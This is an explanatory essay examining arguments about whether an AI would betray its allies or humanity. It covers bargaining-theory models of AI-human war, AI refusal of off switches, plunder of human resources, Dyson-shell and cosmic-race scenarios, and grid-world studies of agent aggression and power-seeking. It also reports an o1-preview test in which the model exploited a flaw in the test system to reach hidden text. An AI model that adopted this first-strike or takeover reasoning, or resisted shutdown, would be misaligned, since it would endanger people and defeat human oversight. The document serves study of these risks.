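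An agent with a modest goal can be in this position even when resources are plentiful. Suppose an AI wants only to keep running until the end of the year and has far more electricity and hardware than it needs. If nobody attacks, it will certainly survive. If it attacks its ally first, it will survive with probability 0.95, and if the ally attacks first, with probability 0.5. Let *s* be the probability that the ally will attack. Waiting gives the AI a survival chance of

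1 − 0.5*s*,

so it does better to strike first if *s* is greater than 0.1. The ally may make the same calculation about the AI. Each could then attack the other although neither wanted anything the other had.

This calculation doesn't include the stock of resources, and the AI's goal has an end date, so neither premise of the betrayal argument is present in its usual form, although one could say that safety is scarce. More resources matter only if they change the probabilities. For example, if the AI used spare hardware for backup copies to raise its chance of surviving an attack to 0.9, it would strike first only if it thought the ally more likely than not to attack. If both sides spent their new wealth on weapons for surprise attacks, both would be less safe. The balance between attack and defence would also matter over astronomical distances.

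Political scientists have a related idea, the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe. A new missile may be meant only for defence, but the neighbours can't be sure of that. Fearon thought this was not enough to explain a war. If both sides really want peace and will attack only if they expect an attack, they have every reason to talk and reassure each other. He found it far-fetched that they would fail to do so if coordination were the only problem.

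This is a reasonable objection, but it assumes that each side knows the other wants peace. An ally planning a surprise attack would give the same reassurances as a peaceful one. For fear to lead to war, the AI needs some reason to think that its ally might be dangerous. The ally might have an open-ended goal, for example, in which case the argument again relies on the premise about goals, now as something the AI suspects about others.

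In Fearon's example, each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

The advantage of striking first also narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. Suppose two parties with linear utility are equally strong, but whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.55. If the stock is 100 units and each side loses 10 by fighting, each needs at least 45 units to refrain from attacking, so an equal split prevents an attack. With 10,000 units and the same losses, each needs at least 5,490, so no split can satisfy both.

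First-strike advantages this large are probably uncommon between countries. Fearon observed that European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet their countries had been at peace with the same military technology before July. He thought such advantages were more likely to worsen other causes of war than to start a war on their own.

### War between AI and humanity

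In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied this theory to AI systems that can reason strategically, are roughly as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with people's. He excluded much stronger systems because they wouldn't bargain with people, just as people don't bargain with ants when they step on an anthill. His argument therefore applies to the period when betrayal would still be risky for an AI.

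Goldstein expects humans and AIs to have unusual difficulty agreeing on who would win a war. Countries can study each other's past wars and military budgets, but humans and AIs have never fought a war. Scores on AI benchmarks don't translate into chances of victory, and researchers understand little of how AIs reach their decisions. He also expects many people to be overconfident, because they will think of AIs as tools and not consider bargaining with them at all.

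He considers shifts in power another major danger. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power, and they may speed up their own improvement. This resembles the two-year example, with people as the declining side. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* similarly argues that countries might attack a rival before it could develop a superintelligence.

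Some compromises would themselves shift power. An AI that let people install an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who let the AI improve itself. Fearon gives a comparable case from 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more.

Such bargains can avoid war, according to Powell, if a concession changes the balance of power only slightly, because the sides can keep adjusting the terms. In his version of the model, if a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, fighting is certain only when a single concession changes the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points. Letting an AI improve itself in limited steps might therefore be safer than Goldstein suggests when he says that no obvious compromise is possible. An off switch that works completely or not at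 all is harder to divide into steps.

Goldstein's remaining concern is how far a war would escalate. Countries often limit wars by respecting obvious boundaries such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no territory or civilians, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. He illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side wants to show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

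His proposed remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how quickly those capabilities grow, property rights for AIs, and a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Most of these would make bargains easier to reach or keep, and none requires more abundant resources. But he assumes conflicting goals, and partly justifies this with instrumental convergence. His analysis therefore still depends on the goal premise, though it shows that an AI and its allies could fight even when a deal would serve everyone's goals better.

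### Would an AI keep its promises?

Commitment problems would disappear if the growing party kept its word. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on this in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They consider a young AI that people could still shut down, which offers to share the universe with humanity if people let it become a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons for refusing. One is that the AI probably won't value promises for their own sake. They think people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them because natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than a precise sense of when a good reputation would help. They doubt that AI training would happen to produce the same dislike.

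The other reason is that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. They compare this to European powers breaking their treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. They acknowledge that many rulers have generously rewarded foreign supporters, so the record is mixed even for humans.

The AI might sincerely want to bind its future self, but people couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone considering a used car that is priced at $8,000 and is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. If the seller can tell that the buyer knows nothing about cars, the seller has a strong incentive to offer a broken one.

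Two superintelligences could do better because they might be able to inspect each other's minds. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, studied simple programs that could read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates with another if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences might also jointly build a third that both trusted to carry out their agreement.

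If this is right, an alliance between AIs could be much more stable than one between AIs and people. That would weaken the argument that AIs would betray each other, but it would be bad for any humans the alliance left out. AIs that want allies would also have a reason to make themselves easy to inspect, as in the story about coalitions.

The claim about broken promises partly depends on the goal premise. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would have no reason to spend a large part of the universe on people, and wouldn't give up even a small amount of resources to keep its word. This conclusion follows if the superintelligence always has a better use for those resources, but not if its goal can be fully met and already has been. They also accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to behave like honourable people. So their argument is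 mainly about whether an AI would keep its earlier promises after becoming a superintelligence.

### Trade with a dispensable ally

An AI may also leave its allies alone because they are useful to it. Economists often explain this with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the gains depend on what each has to give up to make a product.

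*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person and an AI both save energy by trading. The person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. If the person makes one video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 needed to make the hamburgers, and the AI uses 10 joules instead of the 20 needed to make the video.

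But the AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person spent on one, so it would prefer to take the person's energy. The bigger its advantage, the more tempting this becomes, because the ally is wasting more energy that the AI could use. If the person makes 100 videos a day, trade saves the AI enough energy for 50 videos, while seizing the person's supply would give it enough for 50,000. An AI that wanted as many videos as possible that day would try to seize the energy if its chance of success were above one in a thousand, assuming that failure only ended the trade. The article gives a lower figure of one in fifty thousand, but that doesn't count the lost trade.

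Countries rarely face such a choice. Much of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would damage or have to rebuild. An AI that could completely replace its ally's work would lose much less. Its incentive to steal would also depend on its goal. If it wanted only 100 videos a day, trade would already supply them, and theft would save it just the 1,000 joules it spent on hamburgers.

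In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) is more optimistic about a greedy AI. He imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and if they can punish theft effectively, the AI trades with them. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

In his next case, people can't punish the AI but can move to the territory of a rival one. The AI takes only part of their zinc, so that they will stay. If they can't leave, a patient AI taxes them, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more. Suppose taking everything would get it 100 units this year and 20 in each later year, while taxes would get it 60 every year. It prefers taxes if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's.

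Thompson also considers an AI with only one opportunity to steal. People can protect themselves by producing just enough zinc for their own use. The AI can't take zinc that doesn't exist, so if it is patient enough, it pays them in advance to make more. Thompson bases this case on traders who dealt with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

He concludes that an AI would plunder people completely only if they can't punish it, they can't leave, and it is impatient. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. If he is right, plunder isn't the AI's best plan even if its goal is open-ended and the supply of zinc is finite, because it gains more from what its allies will produce than from what they already have.

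This depends heavily on the AI still needing human labour. Thompson argues that it would, because its own computing power would be better spent on harder problems such as interstellar engineering. But an AI could take people's land and energy and build simple machines to do the mining, an option his model leaves out. Suppose it gets no zinc for a year while it replaces people with machines, and then gets 90 units a year. It will prefer this to collecting 60 units a year in taxes if it values next year's zinc more than two-thirds as much as this year's. Patience, which protects people in Thompson's model, would then make the AI more willing to get rid of them.

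Even where Thompson's model applies, people may fare badly. He accepts that the AI could enslave them, and argues only that it would keep them healthy enough to work. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect of its projects, and suggests that people could pay it to stop. An AI with no use for their labour might still accept their resources as payment, but if it could take those resources safely, it would have no reason to trade for them.

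## How large the reachable resources are, and why size may not protect an ally

The Earth holds only a tiny share of the resources an AI could eventually reach, so an AI that no longer needed human labour might still leave people alone, as Tipler expected. Whether it would depends on its goals and on how soon it could get the rest.

### From sunlight to galaxies

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The Earth has a radius *R* of 6,371 kilometres and orbits at a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres, so it catches a fraction *R*²/4*d*² of this power, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. That is still more than 8,000 times the power humanity uses.

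The Sun has more than 99.8% of the solar system's mass, and the Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass. The nearest other star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light years away.

Living things store energy too. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said from memory that burning everything alive on a square metre of land would release about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. A rough check gives a similar figure of about seven times. Land plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, or 3 kilograms per square metre of land. Burning them would release about 110 megajoules per square metre, and sunlight delivers about 16 megajoules per square metre a day at ground level.

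All land plants store about 1.6 × 10²² joules. That would supply humanity's present energy use for about 26 years, but the Sun emits as much in about 40 microseconds. Plants would therefore be a valuable fuel for an AI that had only the Earth's power stations, but almost worthless to one that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

Far more matter and energy lie outside the solar system, but the expansion of space limits how much anyone can reach. Because the expansion is speeding up, even light leaving Earth today would never reach most of the galaxies astronomers can see. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Ord (2021) calculated that people can still affect a region with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe, and at least 10²¹ stars. *A Map of the Universe* similarly estimates that our radio signals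 will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

The region also shrinks over time. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year, or roughly four galaxies. In about 150 billion years, expansion will have cut off each group of galaxies from all the others.

| What an AI would give up | How much that is |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
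| The Earth's matter | 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's mass |
| The energy in land plants | 40 microseconds of the Sun's output, once |
| One year's delay in leaving for other galaxies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable galaxies |
| The whole solar system | at most about 10⁻²¹ of the reachable stars |

Under the standard model of cosmology, the reachable resources are finite, even if space as a whole is infinite. Ord warned that these limits might not apply if the expansion stopped accelerating, and recent measurements raise that possibility. According to *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025), a large survey of galaxies has found evidence that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, is changing over time. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) concluded that dark energy is decaying. In one model they tested, the data favoured a future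 in which the universe might eventually collapse.

If the universe collapsed, an agent would have only a finite time to use resources. If the universe kept expanding but more and more slowly, there might be no limit to what the agent could eventually reach. But nothing travels faster than light, so the agent would still have reached only a finite amount by any particular date.

The total is also a poor guide to what an AI could get early. Dispersing all the Earth's matter against its own gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. Doing the same to the Sun would take tens of millions of years of its present output. Even at the speed of light, other stars are years away and other large galaxies are millions of years away. An AI that started on the Earth would therefore begin with the resources its human allies also use, however much it expected to have later.

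### Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight

In 2024, Yudkowsky argued that the size of the solar system would not lead superintelligences to spare the Earth. Suppose they built a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors surrounding the Sun. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would lose them about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to any stranger who asks, because that serves none of his purposes.

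People might offer the AIs something in return. Yudkowsky compared this to planning to get the $77 by selling Arnault a biscuit. Even if Arnault valued the biscuit at more than $77, he could buy one for much less elsewhere.

Some readers objected that Arnault does give money to charity. Yudkowsky argued only that being able to afford a gift isn't a reason to give it. Another objection is that Arnault couldn't give $77 to everyone, since that would come to more than $600 billion, whereas an AI would have to spare only one Earth. Defenders of the analogy reply that other species and earlier AI systems might have equally good claims on an AI with no special interest in people.

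Yudkowsky said explicitly that his argument assumes at least one superintelligence that "goes hard enough to eat all the sunlight" instead of using a few gigawatts and stopping. He gave several reasons for this goal premise. He argued that a company whose AI went to live in the woods with one solar panel would consider the project a failure and build another. He also thought that training AIs on harder and harder problems would make them more tenacious. Finally, he argued that one insatiable preference among many would be enough to make an AI keep taking resources.

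His example of tenacity was a test of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and got the text that way.

This is good evidence of persistence but not of an open-ended goal, because finding one piece of text completed the task. An AI could be very persistent and still have a goal that a modest amount of resources would satisfy.

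The argument about companies is stronger because it doesn't require every AI to be greedy. If developers keep building systems until they get an ambitious one, the modest ones offer little protection unless somebody uses them to restrain it. But an AI can be ambitious about its work and still care about people, so the argument doesn't show that the ambitious AI would be indifferent to its allies.

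### Early speed and side effects

Soares gave further reasons why an AI that didn't care about people would kill them. One is that extra energy matters most at the beginning, when it could speed up the AI's thinking, engineering and first probes. The AI might then reach some galaxies before they moved out of range.

Suppose that burning the Earth's plants let the AI leave one day earlier. If each year of delay loses four galaxies, a day loses about a hundredth of a galaxy, or about 500 million stars. This is less than a trillionth of the reachable total, but an AI with an open-ended goal, no concern for people and nothing to fear would still burn the plants to get those stars.

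People could also die as a side effect. If the AI's solar collectors blocked the sunlight, the Earth would freeze. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that pollution from rapid industrial growth was a more plausible danger than a Dyson shell. In either case, the AI would harm its allies without wanting anything they owned. A satiable goal makes this less likely because an AI with a small project has less reason to build so much, though even a small project could cause harmful pollution, such as by poisoning a river.

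Soares added that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Fear of such a rival, like the motives in bargaining theory, could apply even to an AI with a satiable goal.

### How much concern would be enough?

Yudkowsky thought that the size of the solar system made almost no difference to whether an AI would spare people. Eight billion human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that cared about people could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system, but having a larger one would not lead an indifferent AI to spare them.

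But an AI might care very slightly about people, and then whether it spares them could depend on how much it would lose by doing so. Christiano estimated that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. At Ord's rate of loss, a billionth corresponds to a delay of about five years, and a trillionth to about two days. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. A month's delay would lose it about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies.

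He argued that even a very weak preference about people would outweigh such a small loss. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they doubt exist.

A weak preference could also lead an AI to harm people. The AI might slightly dislike them, or want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

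Soares answered that making an AI care even a little about people might be almost as hard as giving it good values in general. The AI might also care about something that only resembles people. Humans who wanted to preserve nature might redesign nature so that wild animals no longer suffered, and an AI might likewise replace humanity with a version it preferred. Christiano's reply therefore works only if the AI cares about its allies as they are.

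Whether abundant resources protect an ally also depends on how the AI weighs the ally's survival against its other goals. Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of whatever it owns to keep people alive. Once it had the Sun, it would let Earth's sunlight through, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. If it acquired a second star, that sunlight would be an even smaller share of its energy.

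Yudkowsky is right about a paperclip maximiser with linear utility, because having more stars doesn't make it more willing to give up the Earth's sunlight. An AI whose own goal had an upper limit would be more willing, like the survival-seeker that spared its ally's share.

The risk of a failed attack might protect people even if the AI didn't care about them. Suppose the AI has linear utility and already owns all the sunlight except what falls on the Earth. If failure would make it lose everything, it should attack only if the risk of failure is below about one in 2.2 billion. If failure would destroy only a millionth of its resources, it would accept a risk of up to about one in 2,200. In the break-even model, where the ally held half the stock, an AI with the same utility function would attack at anything better than even odds.

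Leaving people alone could also be risky for the AI. By the same reasoning, it would care more about a one in a billion chance that they would build a rival that took everything than about the Earth's sunlight. Christiano thought that a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the danger from humans to far below one in a billion while using under a trillionth of its resources. Shulman similarly said that an AI society would have the resources for several superintelligent guards per person. Soares thought it would be easier to kill people than to build surveillance they couldn't evade.

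The case that an AI would spare nothing assumes that the AI has an open-ended goal, does not care about people as they are, and faces almost no risk in attacking them. If any one of these assumptions is weakened slightly, the Earth's sunlight may no longer be worth taking. Both sides accept that the Earth's share is tiny, so they are not disagreeing about absolute scarcity.

### Racing for unclaimed resources

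Christiano considered conflict between AIs a more likely cause of human extinction than one indifferent AI collecting resources. A delay of a few days would make almost no difference to the total resources a united AI society could reach. But if two AIs were at war, those days might determine which one got most of the resources, and either might strip the Earth to gain time.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) modelled a race of this kind, in which colonists spread from star to star, build up industry at each one and send out more ships. He assumed that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so the first to arrive at a star gets it. He also assumed that colonists differ in what they value, and that the race lasts long enough for those differences to matter.

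Suppose each colony at the frontier launches 1,000 ships, and an average of two survive to found new colonies. Some colonies could launch earlier, or build faster ships of which only one survives, and still maintain their numbers. Their descendants would get ahead and claim the next stars. The frontier is stable only when colonies have turned all their spare growth into speed, so that an average of one ship from each colony survives.

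Hanson compared this race to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Stars are plentiful in his model, but colonists who stop to use them for anything except expansion fall behind. Those who care most about staying in front come to dominate the frontier, so the race can produce an open-ended goal that few of the first colonists had.

Colonists could avoid the waste by agreeing on limits, but the limits would be hard to enforce. In a mailing-list message the same year, Hanson noted that the resources needed to catch a colonist who had gotten ahead would rise roughly exponentially with the lead. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

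Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, disputed that a race would use up so much. Probes that jumped straight from one galaxy to another would go through few generations, which leaves less time for selection to favour the fastest. There is also a limit to the speed that extra fuel can provide. If a fraction *f* of some mass becomes probes and the rest becomes energy to launch them, their speed in an ideal system is

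*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Converting half the mass into energy gives the probes about 87% of the speed of light. Converting 90% gives them 99.5%, and after that there is hardly any speed left to gain.

Sandberg still thought conflict could be extremely wasteful. Rivals whose probes had reached the same top speed might launch enormous numbers of them, hoping that one would arrive first. He also thought resources would be much more useful in the far future, so using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

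Shulman argued that a civilisation that wanted to create good lives could expand almost as fast as one that wanted only to expand. Its probes would spread first and use the resources for other purposes later. They would have to carry instructions for that later stage, but he suggested that this might slow them by only about one part in a trillion, which would put them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Error-correcting copies could also keep their goals from changing on the way.

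His argument works because the reachable universe is finite, which ends the race before this small handicap matters. If there were always more unclaimed galaxies, the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one. An endless supply would therefore be worse for the more peaceful side in this case.

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished this problem from one that coordination could solve. Two civilisations that want resources for later use both lose if they burn them in a race, so they have a reason to agree to slow down, even if one of them wants to make paperclips. But some agents might have what Carlsmith called "locust-like" values, and want to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Such an agent might burn a galaxy to travel 1% faster, and would have no reason to agree not to.

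A larger universe gives locusts more to consume. Carlsmith thought the best futures would probably require some way to prevent locusts from becoming powerful, but worried that this could mean frightening amounts of central control. The amount needed depends partly on whether locusts could conquer what others had already settled. He said he was no expert on this, and was surprised by how confident some people were that defenders would win. Someone who replied to his talk estimated an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack in most respects.

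### Attack and defence across space

Beren Millidge argued in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that defenders mostly have the advantage, while warning that he was not a physicist. According to an excerpt in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), an invasion fleet's basic weakness is that it has to stop when it arrives. It can't rely on anyone at the destination to slow it down, so it must carry its own braking fuel, which the launch system must also accelerate.

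By Sandberg's formulas, a ship with a perfect engine that has to stop from 87% of the speed of light needs a launch mass 3.7 times the mass it delivers, or about 20 times if it stops from 99.5%. With a fusion engine, stopping from the lower speed would take about 64,000 times the delivered mass. Settlers going to an empty galaxy have the same problem, but they need to deliver only a small probe that can build the rest, while invaders have to deliver enough to defeat an industry that is already there.

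A missile doesn't need to stop, so destroying a distant settlement is easier than capturing it. Millidge's proposed defences include spreading out into billions of small habitats on unpredictable orbits and using lasers to push incoming missiles off course. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a critique of his physics, accepts that his main conclusion may hold but finds errors in several steps of his argument.

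One difficulty for a defender is the short warning time. A missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light takes about 4,000 seconds to cover one light hour, while its light takes 3,600 seconds, so a defender who first saw it at that distance would have only about 400 seconds to react. Scattering may also make energy collection less efficient, because the most efficient structures may be large and unable to dodge.

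Distance can keep the peace if an attack would use up more resources than it captures. Suppose two civilisations with linear utility each own 500 galaxies. If capturing one galaxy uses up 1.2 galaxies' worth of resources, neither gains by attacking, even though both want more. If it uses up only half a galaxy's worth, each has a motive to attack if it expects to win. Both results are the same if they own 500,000 galaxies each. More space helps only if it lets them live so far apart that an attack would use up too many resources to be worthwhile.

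Sandberg suggested that an advanced civilisation could also deter invaders by threatening to destroy its own resources rather than let them be taken. An invader that believed this would expect to lose whatever it spent on the invasion. But the threat works only against an invader that wants the resources. One that feared or hated the defender might be satisfied if the defender's galaxies were useless to everyone.

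None of this offers much protection to people who share a planet with an AI. An attacker there doesn't have to carry braking fuel, and its weapons could arrive within minutes. The AI might already be running the power stations. Settlements in Earth orbit would also be close enough for lasers and debris to reach them quickly.

If galaxies are easy to defend against distant attackers, betraying an ally while it is still nearby could even become more tempting. Rob Wiblin, drawing on Millidge's analysis, concluded that civilisations would probably keep whatever galaxies they settled first. A party's permanent share would then depend heavily on how fast it could expand at the start. Drexler argues that a huge expansion makes sharing attractive, but this assumes that the weaker party can still expect a good share, and a race might leave it with almost nothing.

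Sandberg found that if two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can reach every target first. In one of his examples, the first group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sets off at 83% of the speed of light for a star 200 light years away, arriving after about 240 years. The second group, limited to 55% of the speed of light, would take more than 360 years, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars.

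The second group in this example collects unclaimed resources, but it could also get ahead by seizing the first group's stock before either left. An AI that took one solar system's worth of resources might gain a lead worth billions of galaxies. An agreement on how to divide the galaxies could prevent this, and distance would help protect each side once it had settled its share. Sandberg thought such rules would have to be in place before the settlers lost contact. Until then, each side would have to trust an ally still close enough to attack it.

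## Grid-world experiments with simulated agents

Two allies on the same planet are close enough to attack or block each other from the start. Researchers have studied simplified versions of this situation in grid worlds, simulations where agents move around a small map one square at a time. Many of these agents use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and come to favour those that earned more reward. The two main experiments, from 2017 and 2022, used agents far simpler than current AI systems but let researchers change one condition at a time.

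### Two agents and a patch of apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents collected apples on a map. An agent earned 1 point for each apple, which grew back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earned no points, so an agent's only reason to fire was to have the apples to itself.

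The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed agent stayed away. The agents trained for 40 million steps in each version, in games of 1,000 steps. The researchers measured aggression by counting how often an agent fired its beam while both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time. They were much less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removal was brief.

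Suppose, for simplicity, that each of two agents can collect at most 10 apples in 100 steps. If only 8 apples grow in that time, two agents sharing them equally get 4 each, while one agent alone gets all 8, so removing its rival for all 100 steps gains an agent 4 apples. Removing the rival for 25 steps gains it only 1, which may not make up for the time spent aiming. If 20 apples grow, each agent already collects as many as it can, and removing the rival gains it nothing.

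In the versions of Gathering with the most apples, even agents that weighted future rewards heavily didn't learn to attack. The apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them. The agents' goal was open-ended, since another apple always added a point, so this is evidence that abundance can remove the motive for conflict even when a goal has no upper bound. But abundance had this effect only because an agent with one body could pick a limited number of apples. An AI that could turn its surplus into more apple-pickers would keep raising that limit. The agents also couldn't take over a rival's body and pick apples with it, as an AI might take over an ally's machines.

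Scarcity gave the agents a defensive reason to attack as well as a greedy one. Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive agents against peaceful ones and compared their scores. When the agents faced a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did.

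More patient agents attacked more, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) reported in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive at every level of scarcity. But in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves got a larger reward for catching their prey together, larger networks cooperated more. The researchers attributed both results to larger networks being better at learning difficult behaviour, which meant hitting a moving rival rather than just picking apples in the first game, and coordinating a hunt rather than hunting alone in Wolfpack.

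Gathering leaves out an important part of the betrayal argument, because the two agents were never allies. Neither could help the other collect apples, so an agent that removed its rival lost only the time it spent attacking. The wolves had useful partners, but an uncooperative wolf hunted alone and took nothing from its partner.

### Later versions

Researchers still use these games, and some now have language models control the agents or write their strategies. In the *Gathering* game in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), apples return every 25 steps and a beam removes a rival for 25 steps. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) has five agents and apples that ripen and rot.

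In a related game called Harvest, agents have another reason to exclude rivals. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and stop growing back in any area that the agents have stripped completely. According to *Gossip Agents* (2026), which summarises earlier research on the game, agents eventually learn to keep the apples growing, but they do so by using the beam to reduce the number of active agents. The remaining agents can then harvest without destroying the supply. An agent in this position has a motive to remove even an ally that holds nothing it wants, because the ally is using up something they share.

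Making attacks less effective can also reduce conflict. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) describes a simulated ocean of 256 by 256 squares in which agents look for food and can kill each other. In the original version, one attack killed any agent within range. Halving the damage made agents attack much less often and made each attack much less likely to kill. The population grew larger and ate more of the available food. Halving the damage again made little further difference. These results fit step 5 of the betrayal argument, which is that the agent can win at little loss to itself.

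### Measuring the usefulness of a position

Gathering measured what agents did. POWER, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, measures an agent's prospects across many possible goals. Its formula is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *s* is the current state and *R* is a randomly drawn function that gives each state a reward. *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent could get starting from *s*. In that total, each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor *γ*, which is between 0 and 1. E is the average over all possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the factor in front turns the total into a weighted average per step. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, POWER is too.

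Suppose an agent on a 3×3 grid can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. Each square has a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent cares almost entirely about the next step, it will choose the best square within reach. It has three choices in a corner, four at the middle of an edge and five in the centre. The best of *n* such rewards is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so the agent's POWER is about 0.75 in a corner, 0.80 at an edge and 0.83 in the centre. A patient agent also does best in the centre, because every square is at most two steps away.

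Turner and colleagues used this measure in a theorem that, as Thorstad explains it, aims to show that in some sense most reward functions favour keeping options open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that such theorems are limited because they assume the agent maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards. This assumption is natural in reinforcement learning, but an agent could have other kinds of goals.

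### A human-like agent and a faster AI

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo extended POWER to two agents in a series of experiments that ended with *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022). One agent represented a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent learned first, while the AI agent moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze the human agent's behaviour and had the AI agent learn the best response to it. They intended this to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that people seem to stand still.

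On a 3×3 grid, two agents can be in 81 combinations of positions. Harris and Suo drew many pairs of reward functions and calculated each agent's average POWER in every combination. When the agents always had identical goals, their POWER was equal in all 81, a correlation of 1. The human-like agent had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914). Because the AI had the same goals and was better at achieving them, the human-like agent benefited more from the AI being in a good position than from being in one itself.

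Harris and Suo then drew the two agents' goals independently, and the correlation between their POWER fell to about −0.5. States that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, which Harris and Suo called "instrumental misalignment-by-default". They also mixed independent draws with draws in which both agents had the same goal. The correlation rose to zero when the goals were identical in about a fifth of the draws. This figure depends on how the goals are mixed, so it isn't an estimate of how similar a real AI's goals would have to be to ours.

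The agents were opposed even though they could share a square and nothing was used up, because each agent's reward depended on where both of them stood and they wanted different arrangements. Suppose the human-like agent gets its highest reward when it is in the centre and the AI is in the top left corner. It can reach the centre on its own, but the AI will stay in the corner only if that suits the AI's goal.

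The whole effect on the small grid arises because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. If each reward had depended only on the agent's own square, neither agent's position would have affected the other's POWER, and the correlation between their POWER over all 81 combinations of positions would have been exactly zero, even with unrelated goals. A larger map wouldn't have removed the opposition, because the rewards would still have depended on both positions.

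The result is also weaker evidence for betrayal than the correlation suggests. The AI's POWER hardly depended on the human-like agent's position, because the AI had learned to exploit that agent's fixed behaviour from almost anywhere. The human-like agent did worse when the AI was well placed, but the AI had little to gain by putting the human-like agent in a worse position. This resembles an AI that harms people as a side effect more than one that turns on them to take what they have.

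### Trapping the other agent

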